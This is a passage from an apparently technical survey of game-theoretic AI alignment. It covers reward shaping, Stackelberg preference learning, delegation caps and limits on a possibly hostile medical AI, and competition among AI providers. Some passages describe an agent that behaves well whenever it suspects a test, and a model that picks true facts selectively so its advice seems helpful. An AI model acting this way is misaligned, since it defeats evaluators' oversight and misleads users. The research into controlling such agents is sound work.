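| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
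| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The threshold reward scored highest in every setting, and its responses were about as varied and coherent as those of the other methods. It beat the best alternative by 0.06 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues considered a gain of 0.06 in another test indistinguishable from noise, although that test used a different reward model with its own scale. Min-max comes close in several rows, as the worked example would suggest.

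GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 of the prompts. On average, it rated the threshold method's response at least as good as the alternative in about 67% of comparisons with the unshaped reward, 70% with min-max and 67% with mean-std. These percentages overstate the threshold method's advantage because ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would each score above 50% if there were any ties.

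Unlike in the theorem, the researchers capped k at 2 when they computed the threshold, for numerical stability. With B = 15 and β = 2, which they used in some settings, the formula gives a k of about 1,800, although they also lowered B for prompts whose sampled responses had similar scores. A k of 1 would put the threshold at the sample's average reward, while a k of 1,800 would usually put it near the highest reward in the sample. The tests are therefore better evidence for rewarding above-average responses than for the exact optimum. The threshold still made some difference. On SHP with Qwen, replacing it with the sample average lowered the reward from 3.40 to 3.30 under ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 under controlled decoding.

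Wang and colleagues leave training with threshold rewards to future work. They also assume a benign user, since a reward that exaggerates a malicious user's preferences would make the model more harmful. The derivation does not require this assumption. A developer who cares about harm to others could replace u with u − h, where h(y) is the harm done by response y, and derive a threshold for that objective in the same way.

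A more basic problem is that the available reward models may not be close to u. Wang and colleagues had different reward models rank the same ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Two of them, UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen, disagreed on 40% of the pairs and chose the same best response for only 20% of the prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. When they steered Qwen with Skywork-Qwen under ARGS and scored the results with UltraRM-13B, the threshold reward still beat the unshaped one, but only by 0.06.

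### Earlier work on designing the reward

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) had already made the reward designer the leader. The designer chooses the reward, and the agent finds the best policy for it. The agent has no penalty of its own, so its interests differ from the designer's only where the reward fails to capture what the designer wants.

The designer learns what people want by asking them to compare examples of the agent's behaviour. But a new reward changes the behaviour, and so changes which examples people compare. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that existing methods ignored this dependence and therefore optimised the wrong objective. In simulated robot tasks, they report that their correction needed up to 63% fewer samples. It requires the second derivatives of the agent's objective, a table with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical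 for a language model with billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues don't need this table because the exponential formula already gives the follower's response.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2024, STA-RLHF and SPAC, that reverse the roles by making the language model the leader and the reward model the follower.

### A leader that answers and a follower that improves

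*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains two policies without a reward model. The leader answers the prompt, and the follower sees the prompt and the leader's answer before writing its own. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other, and each policy is trained to produce the preferred answer. Apart from the KL terms, one policy's gain is the other's loss. But the same preference model judges both policies, so they differ mainly in the order in which they move.

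Moving first is a disadvantage in this game, because the follower sees the leader's actual answer and not just the probabilities behind it. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whatever the leader answers, the follower can reply with an answer that two thirds of people prefer to it. If both moved at the same time, each could win half of the comparisons by answering at random.

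No single score can represent this cycle, so the result of ordinary preference training depends on which pairs are in the data. The simultaneous version of the game leads to a policy that picks each of the three answers a third of the time. A user whose favourite is A then has a 56% chance of seeing it within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. The user does better with a follower that always replies with the answer that beats the last one, which raises these chances to 67% and 100%. But with only three answers, any model that never repeated itself would do equally well. The follower should help more when most of the possible answers are bad, because it would skip them.

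Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using one set of parameters for both leader and follower. The preference model favoured the follower's answers over the original model's in 80% of comparisons. The follower won 66% of comparisons against a standard reward-based method, 59% against a method based on the simultaneous game, and 60.5% against the leader answers it had started from. It could also improve other models' answers, but the original model could not. When asked to improve the answers of the model trained on the simultaneous game, the original model produced versions that won only 36% of comparisons.

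A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, the leader scored 72% and the follower 62%. The follower's revisions therefore won more often even though they followed instructions less reliably. Most of the IFEval gap existed before training, since the untrained model's score dropped from 67% to 60% when it played the follower.

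### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

All of these methods depend on a model of human preferences. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the game to look for comparisons that such models get wrong, so that people can label them. They train five preference models on separate data and measure how much the five disagree about a pair of responses. The game is zero-sum. The leader writes a response meant to keep disagreement low, and the follower sees it and writes an alternative meant to make disagreement as high as possible.

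Formenti and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium when both players have KL terms. They also prove that a suitable step-by-step algorithm converges to this equilibrium when the sets of prompts and responses are finite. The follower's policy has the same exponential form as the trained policy above, with disagreement in place of reward. The leader favours responses that leave the follower little to gain, even from its best reply.

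Disagreement among the five models was a moderately good sign of error. The experiment used another language model as an oracle, treating its judgements as the truth. The five models' average prediction matched the oracle in 92% of the comparisons with the least disagreement and in 59% of those with the most. Disagreement exceeded a set threshold in 10% of comparisons for the untrained policies and 34% for the trained ones. Comparisons that were both above the threshold and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all comparisons.

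That success is measured in errors per comparison generated, but human labels usually cost more than generated text. Of the comparisons that passed the threshold, about 30% were errors for the trained policies and roughly 44% for the untrained ones. The untrained policies also had more errors overall, 34% against 19%. A developer with a fixed labelling budget might therefore find more mistakes by generating many ordinary comparisons and labelling those with the most disagreement. The trained policies could still be worth using if they find different kinds of error. Formenti and colleagues used small models and have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors they found makes a preference model harder to exploit.

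## When should a user limit an agent's choices instead of instructing it?

Even a good request helps only if the agent acts on it, so a user who doubts that it will can restrict what the agent is able to do. A traveller might let a booking agent choose any hotel under $200 a night, and a company might give a coding agent access to some folders but not others. The user is still the leader in a Stackelberg game, but commits to a set of permitted options instead of a report u′, and the agent picks its favourite. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) studied this kind of commitment.

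The user lets the agent choose because the agent knows more, and limits the choice because the agent wants something slightly different.

### The best cap

Suppose an agent buys computing capacity for a user. The user needs an amount θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. If the agent buys y, the user loses (y − θ)². The agent would ideally buy θ + b, where b is a positive bias, and it loses (y − θ − b)². This is the standard textbook case of delegation, with the purchase added for illustration.

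An agent with full freedom buys θ + b, so the user always loses b². A user who doesn't delegate can do no better than buy 1/2, for an expected loss of 1/12. With a cap of c, the agent buys θ + b when that is below c, and buys c otherwise. The user's expected loss is then

- b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the needs for which the agent gets its ideal amount, and the second covers those for which the cap stops it. Raising c changes the expected loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is negative below c = 1 − b and positive above it. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

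| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the cap | Loss without delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The best cap binds when the need is between 1 − 2b and 1. The average need in that range is 1 − b, so an agent that hits the cap buys what the user would have bought knowing only that the need was in that range. At b = 0.3 the user would rather do without the agent than give it full freedom, but delegating with a cap is better than either. At b = 0.5 the best cap leaves the agent no discretion, and it always buys 1/2.

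Asking the agent for advice and then choosing how much capacity to buy works less well than the cap. At b = 0.2, the agent would exaggerate and the user would discount its advice. The agent can credibly convey at most whether the need is above or below 0.1, which leaves an expected loss of 0.061, about twice the loss with the cap. A user who delegates gives up the chance to second-guess the agent, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate.

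Banning options in the middle of the range doesn't help either. If the user removes a stretch of width w, an agent whose ideal option falls inside it chooses the nearer edge instead. It moves down as often as up, so its average bias stays the same, but the extra error raises the expected loss by w²/12 in those cases.

### Does closer alignment always earn more freedom?

In the example, the best cap rises as the bias falls, and a perfectly aligned agent needs no cap. This is the usual lesson of the theory, and it assumes that the user can commit to the limit, knows the bias b, and cannot pay the agent to behave differently. It also assumes that the bias is the same at every level of need and that all levels are equally likely. If high needs were much rarer than low ones, forbidding some choices in the middle of the range could be worthwhile, because the agent would move down more often than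 up, which would offset some of its bias.

The agent also has to know θ already. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent who must expend effort to get information and can choose what to look into. Such an agent tends to seek confirmation of what it already believes is best. The paper finds that the principal benefits from an agent who starts out less certain about which option is best, even though its beliefs then differ from the principal's. This result concerns beliefs rather than preferences, but it means that the most closely aligned agent isn't always the best one to delegate to.

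The user may lose little by not knowing the bias b exactly. Suppose the user sets a cap of 0.8, expecting a bias of 0.2. If the bias is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.010, the same as with no cap. If it is 0.4, the loss is 0.088 instead of 0.160, though the user would have done slightly better without the agent. A user who knows that the bias is 0.2 in size, but not its direction, can permit any purchase between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected loss is still 0.029, because only the limit on the side of the agent's bias ever constrains it.

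If the user knew b and the agent took requests literally, though, an instruction would work better than any cap. The user could cancel the bias without loss by telling the agent to buy b less than it thought right, much as the report u + γ cancelled the penalty. Limits are useful when the user can't express the correction, doesn't know how large it should be, or doubts that the agent will act on it. Something other than the agent must also enforce the limit, such as a bank that can decline payments over it whatever the agent's objective is.

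### An agent that may be working against its user

A hostile objective makes all discretion dangerous, unlike a bias of known size. Suppose the user permits purchases between 0.4 and 0.6. Giving this discretion to a perfectly aligned agent reduces the expected loss from 0.083 to 0.043, but giving it to a hostile agent raises the loss to 0.143. A user who can't tell which agent they have must weigh the chance of a lower loss against the risk of a higher one.

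Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study this problem with the example of a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The leader, which they call the designer, uses the AI rather than building it, as a hospital would. Helping a patient counts as 1, harming one as −1, and not treating one as 0. The hospital knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients, such as an age group. The AI can also use covariates, which are further facts about each patient such as genetic markers or medical images, and it knows exactly how they relate to success. The AI's goal is either the same as the hospital's or the exact opposite.

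The hospital can limit the AI in two ways. It can fix the share of each group to treat, which it can check afterwards even if it can't judge individual decisions. It can also choose the covariates, and so control how much they can reveal. Formally, it sets lower and upper limits on the probability that treatment will help a patient, given that patient's covariates.

For each design, Fudenberg and Liang calculate a best-case and a worst-case payoff. In the best case the AI is aligned and the covariates are as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case the AI is hostile and the covariates are as useful as possible for doing harm. The hospital maximises

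- η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff,

where η is the weight it puts on the worst case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this criterion in 1951.

In an example with 900 patients, 400 would benefit from treatment and η = 5/8. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. If it lets the AI see every covariate and choose 400 patients to treat, the best case is 400 successes and the worst is 400 failures. The weighted payoff is −100, so the hospital would rather not use the AI. Fixing a different number of patients doesn't help, because with unrestricted covariates each unit of best-case gain adds at least one unit of worst-case loss.

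Now suppose the hospital uses only covariates that never put a patient's chance of benefiting below one third. A test might meet this condition if a positive result proved that treatment would help and a negative result were only weak evidence that it wouldn't. The hospital lets the AI choose 150 patients. In the best case all 150 benefit, and in the worst case 50 benefit and 100 suffer harm, for a payoff of −50. The weighted payoff is 25, so the AI is now worth using.

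#### How much should the AI know?

To find the best design for a group with success rate p below one half, let f be the lowest chance of benefiting that the covariates can reveal, and put no limit on the highest. The hospital treats a share r = (p − f)/(1 − f) of the group, the largest share that could all be certain to benefit. In the worst case each of these patients has only a chance f of benefiting, so the weighted payoff per patient is

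- r × [1 − 2η(1 − f)].

Raising f makes the hospital treat fewer people but protects those it does treat. The payoff is highest at f = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)). If this value is below 0, the hospital should not restrict the covariates, and if it is above p, the hospital should not use the AI. The table applies the formula to the 900 patients.

| Weight η on the worst case | Lowest chance revealed, f | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
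|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or less | 0% | 400 | +400 | −400 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 229 | +229 | −112 |
| 0.625 | 33% | 150 | +150 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 51 | +51 | −9 |
| 0.9 or more | No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the frontier, the pairs of payoffs where the hospital can improve one only by worsening the other. A more cautious hospital gives up much of the best-case payoff, but gets a better tradeoff between the two. Each unit of worst-case loss raises the best-case payoff by one unit in the first row and by more than five in the fourth.

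The hospital should restrict evidence of benefit and evidence of harm differently, depending on what it would do without the AI. When treatment is unlikely to help, the hospital would treat nobody by default and uses the AI to find exceptions. It should let the AI see conclusive evidence that treatment will work, but may want to hide conclusive evidence that treatment will harm, since a hostile AI would use that to choose patients to hurt. When treatment usually helps, the hospital would treat everyone by default and uses the AI to decide whom not to treat. It should then let the AI see conclusive evidence of harm, but may want to hide conclusive evidence of benefit.

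Fudenberg and Liang also ask which groups the hospital should let the AI make decisions about. They assign different success rates to three age groups, and their formula gives the cutoffs below.

| Age group | Treatment helps | Default | Use the AI if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4 in 9 | Treat nobody | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7 in 10 | Treat everybody | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1 in 10 | Treat nobody | 0.56 |

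As a hospital grows more cautious, it stops using the AI for the oldest group first. Only one in ten of these patients benefits from treatment, so the hospital can't keep f above 10%, and a hostile AI could choose patients whom treatment would almost certainly harm. The AI is safest to use where the expected benefit and harm of treating the average patient are nearly equal. If a benefit and a harm are the same size, this means a success rate near one half. If a harm were three times as large as a benefit, it would mean a rate near three quarters, because treatment would be worthwhile only above that rate.

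The 2025 version of the paper recommended revealing attributes that identify rare groups of patients with a high need for treatment and pooling everyone else. The 2026 revision gives similar advice for groups that rarely benefit from treatment, but the opposite advice for groups that usually benefit. It also adds the fixed treatment rates.

These limits may be harder to set than Fudenberg and Liang assume. They treat the limits as free choices and leave open which ones real data can support. In practice, a hospital has to be sure how much a set of covariates can reveal, even to an AI that finds patterns better than its staff do. Postcodes and shopping records, for example, might each look harmless but predict a great deal together. Fudenberg and Liang also leave out partial alignment, where the AI puts some weight on the hospital's payoff. Their worst-case guarantee still holds for such an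 AI, since it can do no more damage than an AI whose objective is the exact opposite of the hospital's, but the guarantee may be far too pessimistic.

### When is an imperfectly aligned agent good enough?

People often delegate to experts whose interests differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that whether to delegate to an agent should depend on its alignment (how closely its values match the user's), the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach (the range of decisions and options open to it). The user may be uncertain about all three.

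A user should be willing to hand over any decision whatsoever only if the agent meets a very demanding condition. Whenever the user would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Suppose they would disagree about options A and B. Someone could then construct a decision in which the agent chooses between A and B if it has those beliefs and values, and in which its choice makes no difference otherwise. The agent would choose the option the user likes less in the only case where the choice matters. The proof in the extended version, by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), assumes a set of options rich enough to construct such decisions.

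No real agent is likely to pass this test, but a user who limits the agent's choices doesn't need the agent to pass it. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the agent only decides whether to accept a bet on rain. It puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when rain is certain and 40% on days when rain is impossible. The user, who can't tell these days apart, should let the agent decide at any odds, even though a user who knew how the agent formed its forecasts would sometimes overrule it.

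For a limited range of decisions, the user can compare average results. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box and take whatever gain or loss it contains, or leave it shut and get 0. Bob can decide for her after learning one amount that the box does not contain. In the first version, the box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and Bob values each outcome of opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. In the second, the amounts are −400, 25, 100 and 225, and Bob cares about the square root of any gain or loss. The paper doesn't calculate what a perfectly aligned Bob would achieve, but adding that case would show separately how much his information helps and how much his misalignment hurts.

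| Possible amounts | Alice decides | Aligned Bob decides | Misaligned Bob decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −400, 25, 100, 225 | 0 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

Alice should make the decision herself in the first game and delegate it to Bob in the second. In the first game, Bob's information gains her only 0.33, less than the 0.42 she loses from his misalignment. In the second, without his information she would have to leave every box shut to avoid risking the large loss, and his misalignment removes only about a fifth of the benefit.

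Herrmann and colleagues attribute this result to Bob's risk aversion, but that seems wrong. The $400 loss is 16 times the $25 gain in money but only 4 times as large in Bob's utility, so he worries about it less than Alice does. They also say that Alice should delegate even if she has to pay Bob $50. She would then lose about $27 on average, or about $2 if she paid only when he opened the box, and she can avoid either loss by leaving the box shut. If she pays him whether or not he opens it, the example supports delegation only for a fee below about $23.

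An agent's reach, meaning the options and situations it has access to, can matter even when the agent has no better information than the user. Suppose Alice meets three kinds of box with an average payoff of 0.67, while Bob also meets two better kinds, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he charges her 1. She could even gain by delegating to someone who wants to hurt her, if his worst option were better for her than her own best option. But reach can also make an agent more dangerous. An AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or enter high-stakes negotiations that its user would never have faced. The user can limit the agent's choices to keep the useful part of its reach and remove some of the dangerous part.

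### Planning for the worst case or for the average

A user who cares only about the worst case follows the maximin rule (formalised by Gilboa and Schmeidler in 1989, as cited in an earlier draft by Fudenberg and Liang). In the hospital example, this means η = 1, and the hospital never lets the AI affect a decision. Herrmann and colleagues instead average over everything that might happen, which requires probabilities for how the agent will behave and what decisions it will face.

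Those probabilities are hardest to estimate when the possible loss is very large, as with catastrophic misuse, because even a tiny risk can then decide the user's choice. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure is below 1 in 10,000, the user would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, even if the agent's failures were random. If the agent behaved well whenever it suspected a test, no number of trials would be enough. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen also argue in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* that standard alignment tests would fall short for advanced AI systems. Herrmann and colleagues concede that learning by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

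However, a strict worst-case rule treats remote possibilities the same as likely ones. It would have ruled out most of the doctors and advisers that people rightly rely on. It also depends on judgements of probability, because someone has to decide which disasters to count. The hospital's worst case, for example, assumes that a hostile AI can't falsify the treatment records or learn more from the covariates than the hospital allowed. If the hospital counted every conceivable failure, it would have no guarantee left to maximise.

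The weight η can also look too cautious. If the best and worst cases were the only possibilities, η would be the probability of the worst case, and a hospital that put that probability below one quarter should not restrict the covariates in any group. But an aligned AI may also have useless covariates, which Fudenberg and Liang's best case leaves out. They suggest separating uncertainty about the AI from uncertainty about the data in future work.

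A limit lets the user combine worst-case planning with probability estimates, because it fixes the worst case before the user has to estimate any probabilities. Suppose a user gives an agent a payment card with a spending cap. A hostile agent would waste the full amount, while an aligned agent would find fewer additional worthwhile purchases with each increase in the cap.

| Cap | Gain if aligned | Loss if hostile | Average if 1% hostile | Average if 10% hostile |
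|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $100 | $19 | $8 |
| $1,000 | $50 | $1,000 | $40 | −$55 |
| $10,000 | $70 | $10,000 | −$31 | −$937 |

A user confident that the risk is 1% should choose the $1,000 cap, if they can afford to lose $1,000. A user who thinks the risk might be as high as 10% should choose the $100 cap, which yields a gain on average at either level of risk. The $10,000 cap is a bad choice at both levels, although an aligned agent would earn the most with it.

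## What changes when the AI provider commits first, and does competition protect the user?

A user who writes an instruction or caps an agent's spending moves before the agent does. But the company that supplies the agent has usually moved even earlier, by training and releasing a model. Users then try the model, learn how it behaves and adapt to it. In this version of the game, the provider is the leader and the user is the follower. The provider here is a designer with a stake in what its users eventually do. For example, it may want them to buy a certain product.

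The user still makes the final decision, so the provider can influence it only through the information in its model's output. A provider without competitors can still leave the user no better off than with no advice, even if all of the model's output is true.

### Honest but selective advice

Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model in 2011. In it, a sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each message implies, and then acts.

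Suppose a user is deciding whether to buy an accounting program that suits 30% of businesses. The user gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Without more information, the user doesn't buy and is right 70% of the time. The program's seller also provides an AI assistant, which can test the program on the user's accounts and truthfully report whether it passed. The seller gets 1 if the user decides correctly, since satisfied customers are good for business, plus 2 if the user buys.

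With a strict test, the program passes only when it suits the user, so the user always decides correctly and the seller gets 1.6 on average. The seller does better with a lax test, which the program always passes when it suits the user and also passes in three sevenths of the other cases. The program then passes 60% of the time, and it suits the user in half of those cases. A user who sees a pass is therefore indifferent between buying and not buying, but the seller can break the tie by making the test very slightly stricter. The user then buys after every pass, which raises the seller's average payoff to about 1.9.

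This user knows exactly how lax the test is and draws the right conclusion from every result, but still decides correctly only 70% of the time. The lax test leads to twice as many purchases as the strict one, and all the extra purchases are mistakes.

The seller gains from the lax test only because it has committed to using that test. If the seller could secretly switch to a test that the program always passed, it would. A user who foresaw this would ignore the results and never buy, and the seller would then get only 0.7.

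### Advice that only seems helpful

A model can be just as useless when nobody has a stake in what the user buys. Immorlica and colleagues give an example of a model whose objective rewards advice that seems helpful at the time. A user chooses between a safe product worth 0 and a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. Its average value is −0.25, so a user without advice picks the safe product. The model knows both features but can describe only one, and must do so truthfully. Its reward is how much the description would raise the user's expected payoff if the user took it at face value.

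If the model mentions a bad feature, the user keeps to the safe choice and the model earns nothing. If it mentions a good feature, the risky product looks worth 0.5 on average and the model earns 0.5. The model therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns from hearing about a good feature only that the features are not both bad. In the three remaining cases the risky product is worth 2, −1 and −1, which averages 0, so the user gains nothing from the advice.

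The harm comes entirely from how the model selects its facts. If it described a feature at random, the user would gain 0.25 on average. If it mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, the user would gain 0.5, as much as from knowing both features. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a provider might avoid the problem by waiting until users have acted on the advice before asking how satisfied they are.

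### When the assistant picks a short list

So far we have assumed that the user interprets everything correctly, but real users make mistakes. An assistant can help by removing options they might choose by accident. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an assistant that shows its own top-ranked options to a user, who picks from them. The user's ranking, and possibly the assistant's, contains random errors.

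In one example, a user named Alice chooses between three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and picks the second best by mistake the other 10%. A map service shows her only the best and worst routes, because it ranks the worst above the second best. Alice never confuses these two, so she always picks the best route. A service that used her true ranking would have shown her the best two, and she would still have picked the wrong one 10% of the time.

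This kind of misalignment helps only under certain conditions. When only one option has any value, the ideal assistant ranks it first and the others in the reverse of the user's order. Swapping the user's favourite with a worse option always does harm. Swapping two lesser options tends to help if the favourite is far more valuable than either, the user is fairly accurate, and the two options are far apart in the user's ranking. It does harm if the user is very inaccurate or if both options are nearly as good as the favourite.

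In another example from Song and colleagues, four options are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, and the assistant swaps the second and third. At the accuracy they assume, the user wrongly prefers the second-best option to the best 27% of the time, but prefers the third-best to the best only 16% of the time. The user loses at most 1 when the swap removes the second-best option, and the swap reduces the chance of a mistake that loses 98 or 99.

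"Aligned" has a narrow meaning in these results. The aligned assistant ranks the options as the user does and shows the top ones, without considering what the user will do with the list. An assistant designed to get Alice onto the best route would leave out the second-best route. The results therefore support assistants that anticipate their users' mistakes much more strongly than they support assistants whose goals differ from their users'.

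One assistant may also serve many kinds of user. The assistant that maximises their total payoff never randomises the list of options it shows, but it may ignore a group that makes up 1% of users and leave them worse off than if they had chosen alone. Song and colleagues find that a little randomness can sometimes make every group better off than it would be without the assistant. An option that appears occasionally is valuable to people who want it, while most others recognise that it isn't for them and skip it.

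### Two providers with opposite biases

Competition can protect users much more reliably than a lucky difference in rankings can. In the accounting program example, suppose a rival company also offers an assistant. The rival gets 1 if the user decides correctly, plus 2 if the user does not buy the seller's program. The user compares the two assistants and uses whichever leads to better decisions on average. Each company's payoff depends on the user's decision, even if the user picks the other company's assistant.

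| What the user learns | User's payoff | Seller's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Result of the lax test | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Whether the program is suitable | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Without competition, the seller would offer the lax test and the rival would reveal nothing. But if the user relies on the lax test, the rival can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2.4 by offering a strict one. If the user relies on the rival's silent assistant, the seller can raise its payoff from 0.7 to 1.6 by offering a strict test.

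The user also gets at least 1 in every other equilibrium. In each row, the average of the two companies' payoffs is 1 more than the user's payoff, because the companies' biases cancel out. If the user got less than 1, the companies' average would be lower than with a strict test. At least one company would then gain by offering that test, since the user would switch to it, so the outcome could not be an equilibrium.

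Biases of different sizes can also cancel. If the rival gained 6 from a lost sale instead of 2, the biases would cancel in a weighted average that counted the seller's payoff three times as heavily as the rival's, and the user would again get 1 in every equilibrium.

### The general result

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend this argument to any number of providers and to conversations of many rounds. They model the interaction as follows:

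- Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model continues any conversation.
- The user observes these rules and decides how to question the models and how to act on their answers.
- The user and the models observe different facts about the situation. All the models observe the same facts.
- The user talks to each model separately for a fixed number of rounds, and can use one model's answers when questioning another.
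- The user acts. The action and the true state of the world determine the payoffs of the user and every provider.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, stays close to the user's utility. Write Uᵢ for the utility of provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action a and state y,

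- |Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the condition requires u to lie near this hull, up to a constant. No single provider's utility has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees that hold in every Nash equilibrium between the providers. In the table, V is the utility the user could get from a single, perfectly aligned model, and OPT is the utility the user could get by knowing everything they and the models observe.

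| What the user does | Further assumption | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the models and responds optimally | An aligned model could lead the user to the best action | V − 2ε |
| Consults all the models, honestly reports beliefs and chooses with some randomness | The user's facts and the models' facts are substitutes | OPT − 2ε − further errors |
| Compares the models and then uses only the best one | None | V − 2ε |

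The proof is easiest to follow for a user who picks one model. Suppose the user's utility in equilibrium were below V − 2ε. Any provider could then attract the user by deploying the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider did so. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this. Writing "aligned" for the outcome under that rule,

- V ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(aligned) + c + ε ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(equilibrium) + c + ε ≤ u(equilibrium) + 2ε.

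The outer steps use the convex-hull condition, and the middle step holds because no provider gains by switching. The user's utility is therefore at least V − 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. The loss has the same form as the 2ε bound for a single agent whose objective is close to the user's, but here only an average of the providers' objectives has to be close.

When the user consults all the models at once, the assumption in the top row ensures that if the aligned rule leads the user to the best action, the user takes that action whichever provider deployed the rule. Without that assumption, the result might depend on which provider switched to the rule, because the user also hears from the others.

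#### Users who choose with some randomness

The guarantee in the middle row requires only that an aligned model could give the user a good estimate of each action's value. The user reports their current estimates in every round, then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(s × its estimated value), where s measures how strongly the user favours better actions. Because the choice is random, a small change in the estimates changes the user's behaviour only slightly, so it matters little which provider switched. The user loses at most log(number of actions)/s by choosing this way. With ten actions, s must be at least about 23 to keep this loss below 0.1.

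In this model, the two parties' information is a substitute if learning one party's facts makes the other's less useful, as with two imperfect measurements of the same thing. Under this condition, honest conversation brings the user's estimates close to the truth, but with two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee estimates within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem does not show that they do. The guarantee for a user who compares models and picks one seems more relevant to practice, since a company might test several models before signing with one provider.

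#### Why consulting several models is not enough

The providers must also respond to each other. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor prefers convictions and a defence lawyer prefers acquittals, but both also care whether the verdict is correct. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, so the condition holds exactly.

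Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because without more information the judge would always convict. The defence lawyer sends a signal that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which makes it just credible enough for the judge to acquit. A judge who listens to both lawyers gets 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone without listening to either. With full information the judge would get 2. A user who asks several chatbots the same question may likewise gain nothing from their answers if the providers ignored the competition when designing the chatbots.

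### How plausible is the convex-hull condition?

Collina and colleagues suggest two ways the condition could arise. In one, drug companies sponsor medical models. Each model's objective rewards good treatment for patients but also favours its sponsor's drugs. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the biases cancel out if every relevant company has a model on the market.

In the other case, every developer tries to match the user's utility but makes independent random errors that average out to zero, so the average of many models is close to the user's utility. However, with ten actions, ten states and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires 415 models for an ε of 0.1. Fewer would be enough, but only a handful of companies build leading AI models.

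Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios. One prompt stood for the user, and 100 rephrased versions of it stood for the providers. The best weighted combination of the providers' scores matched the user's with a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single provider. In a similar test with film ratings, where the average rating by real people stood for the user, the reduction was about 75%, or 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. The best combinations gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 versions for the moral scenarios and 26 for the films. The results were similar when the prompts described different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

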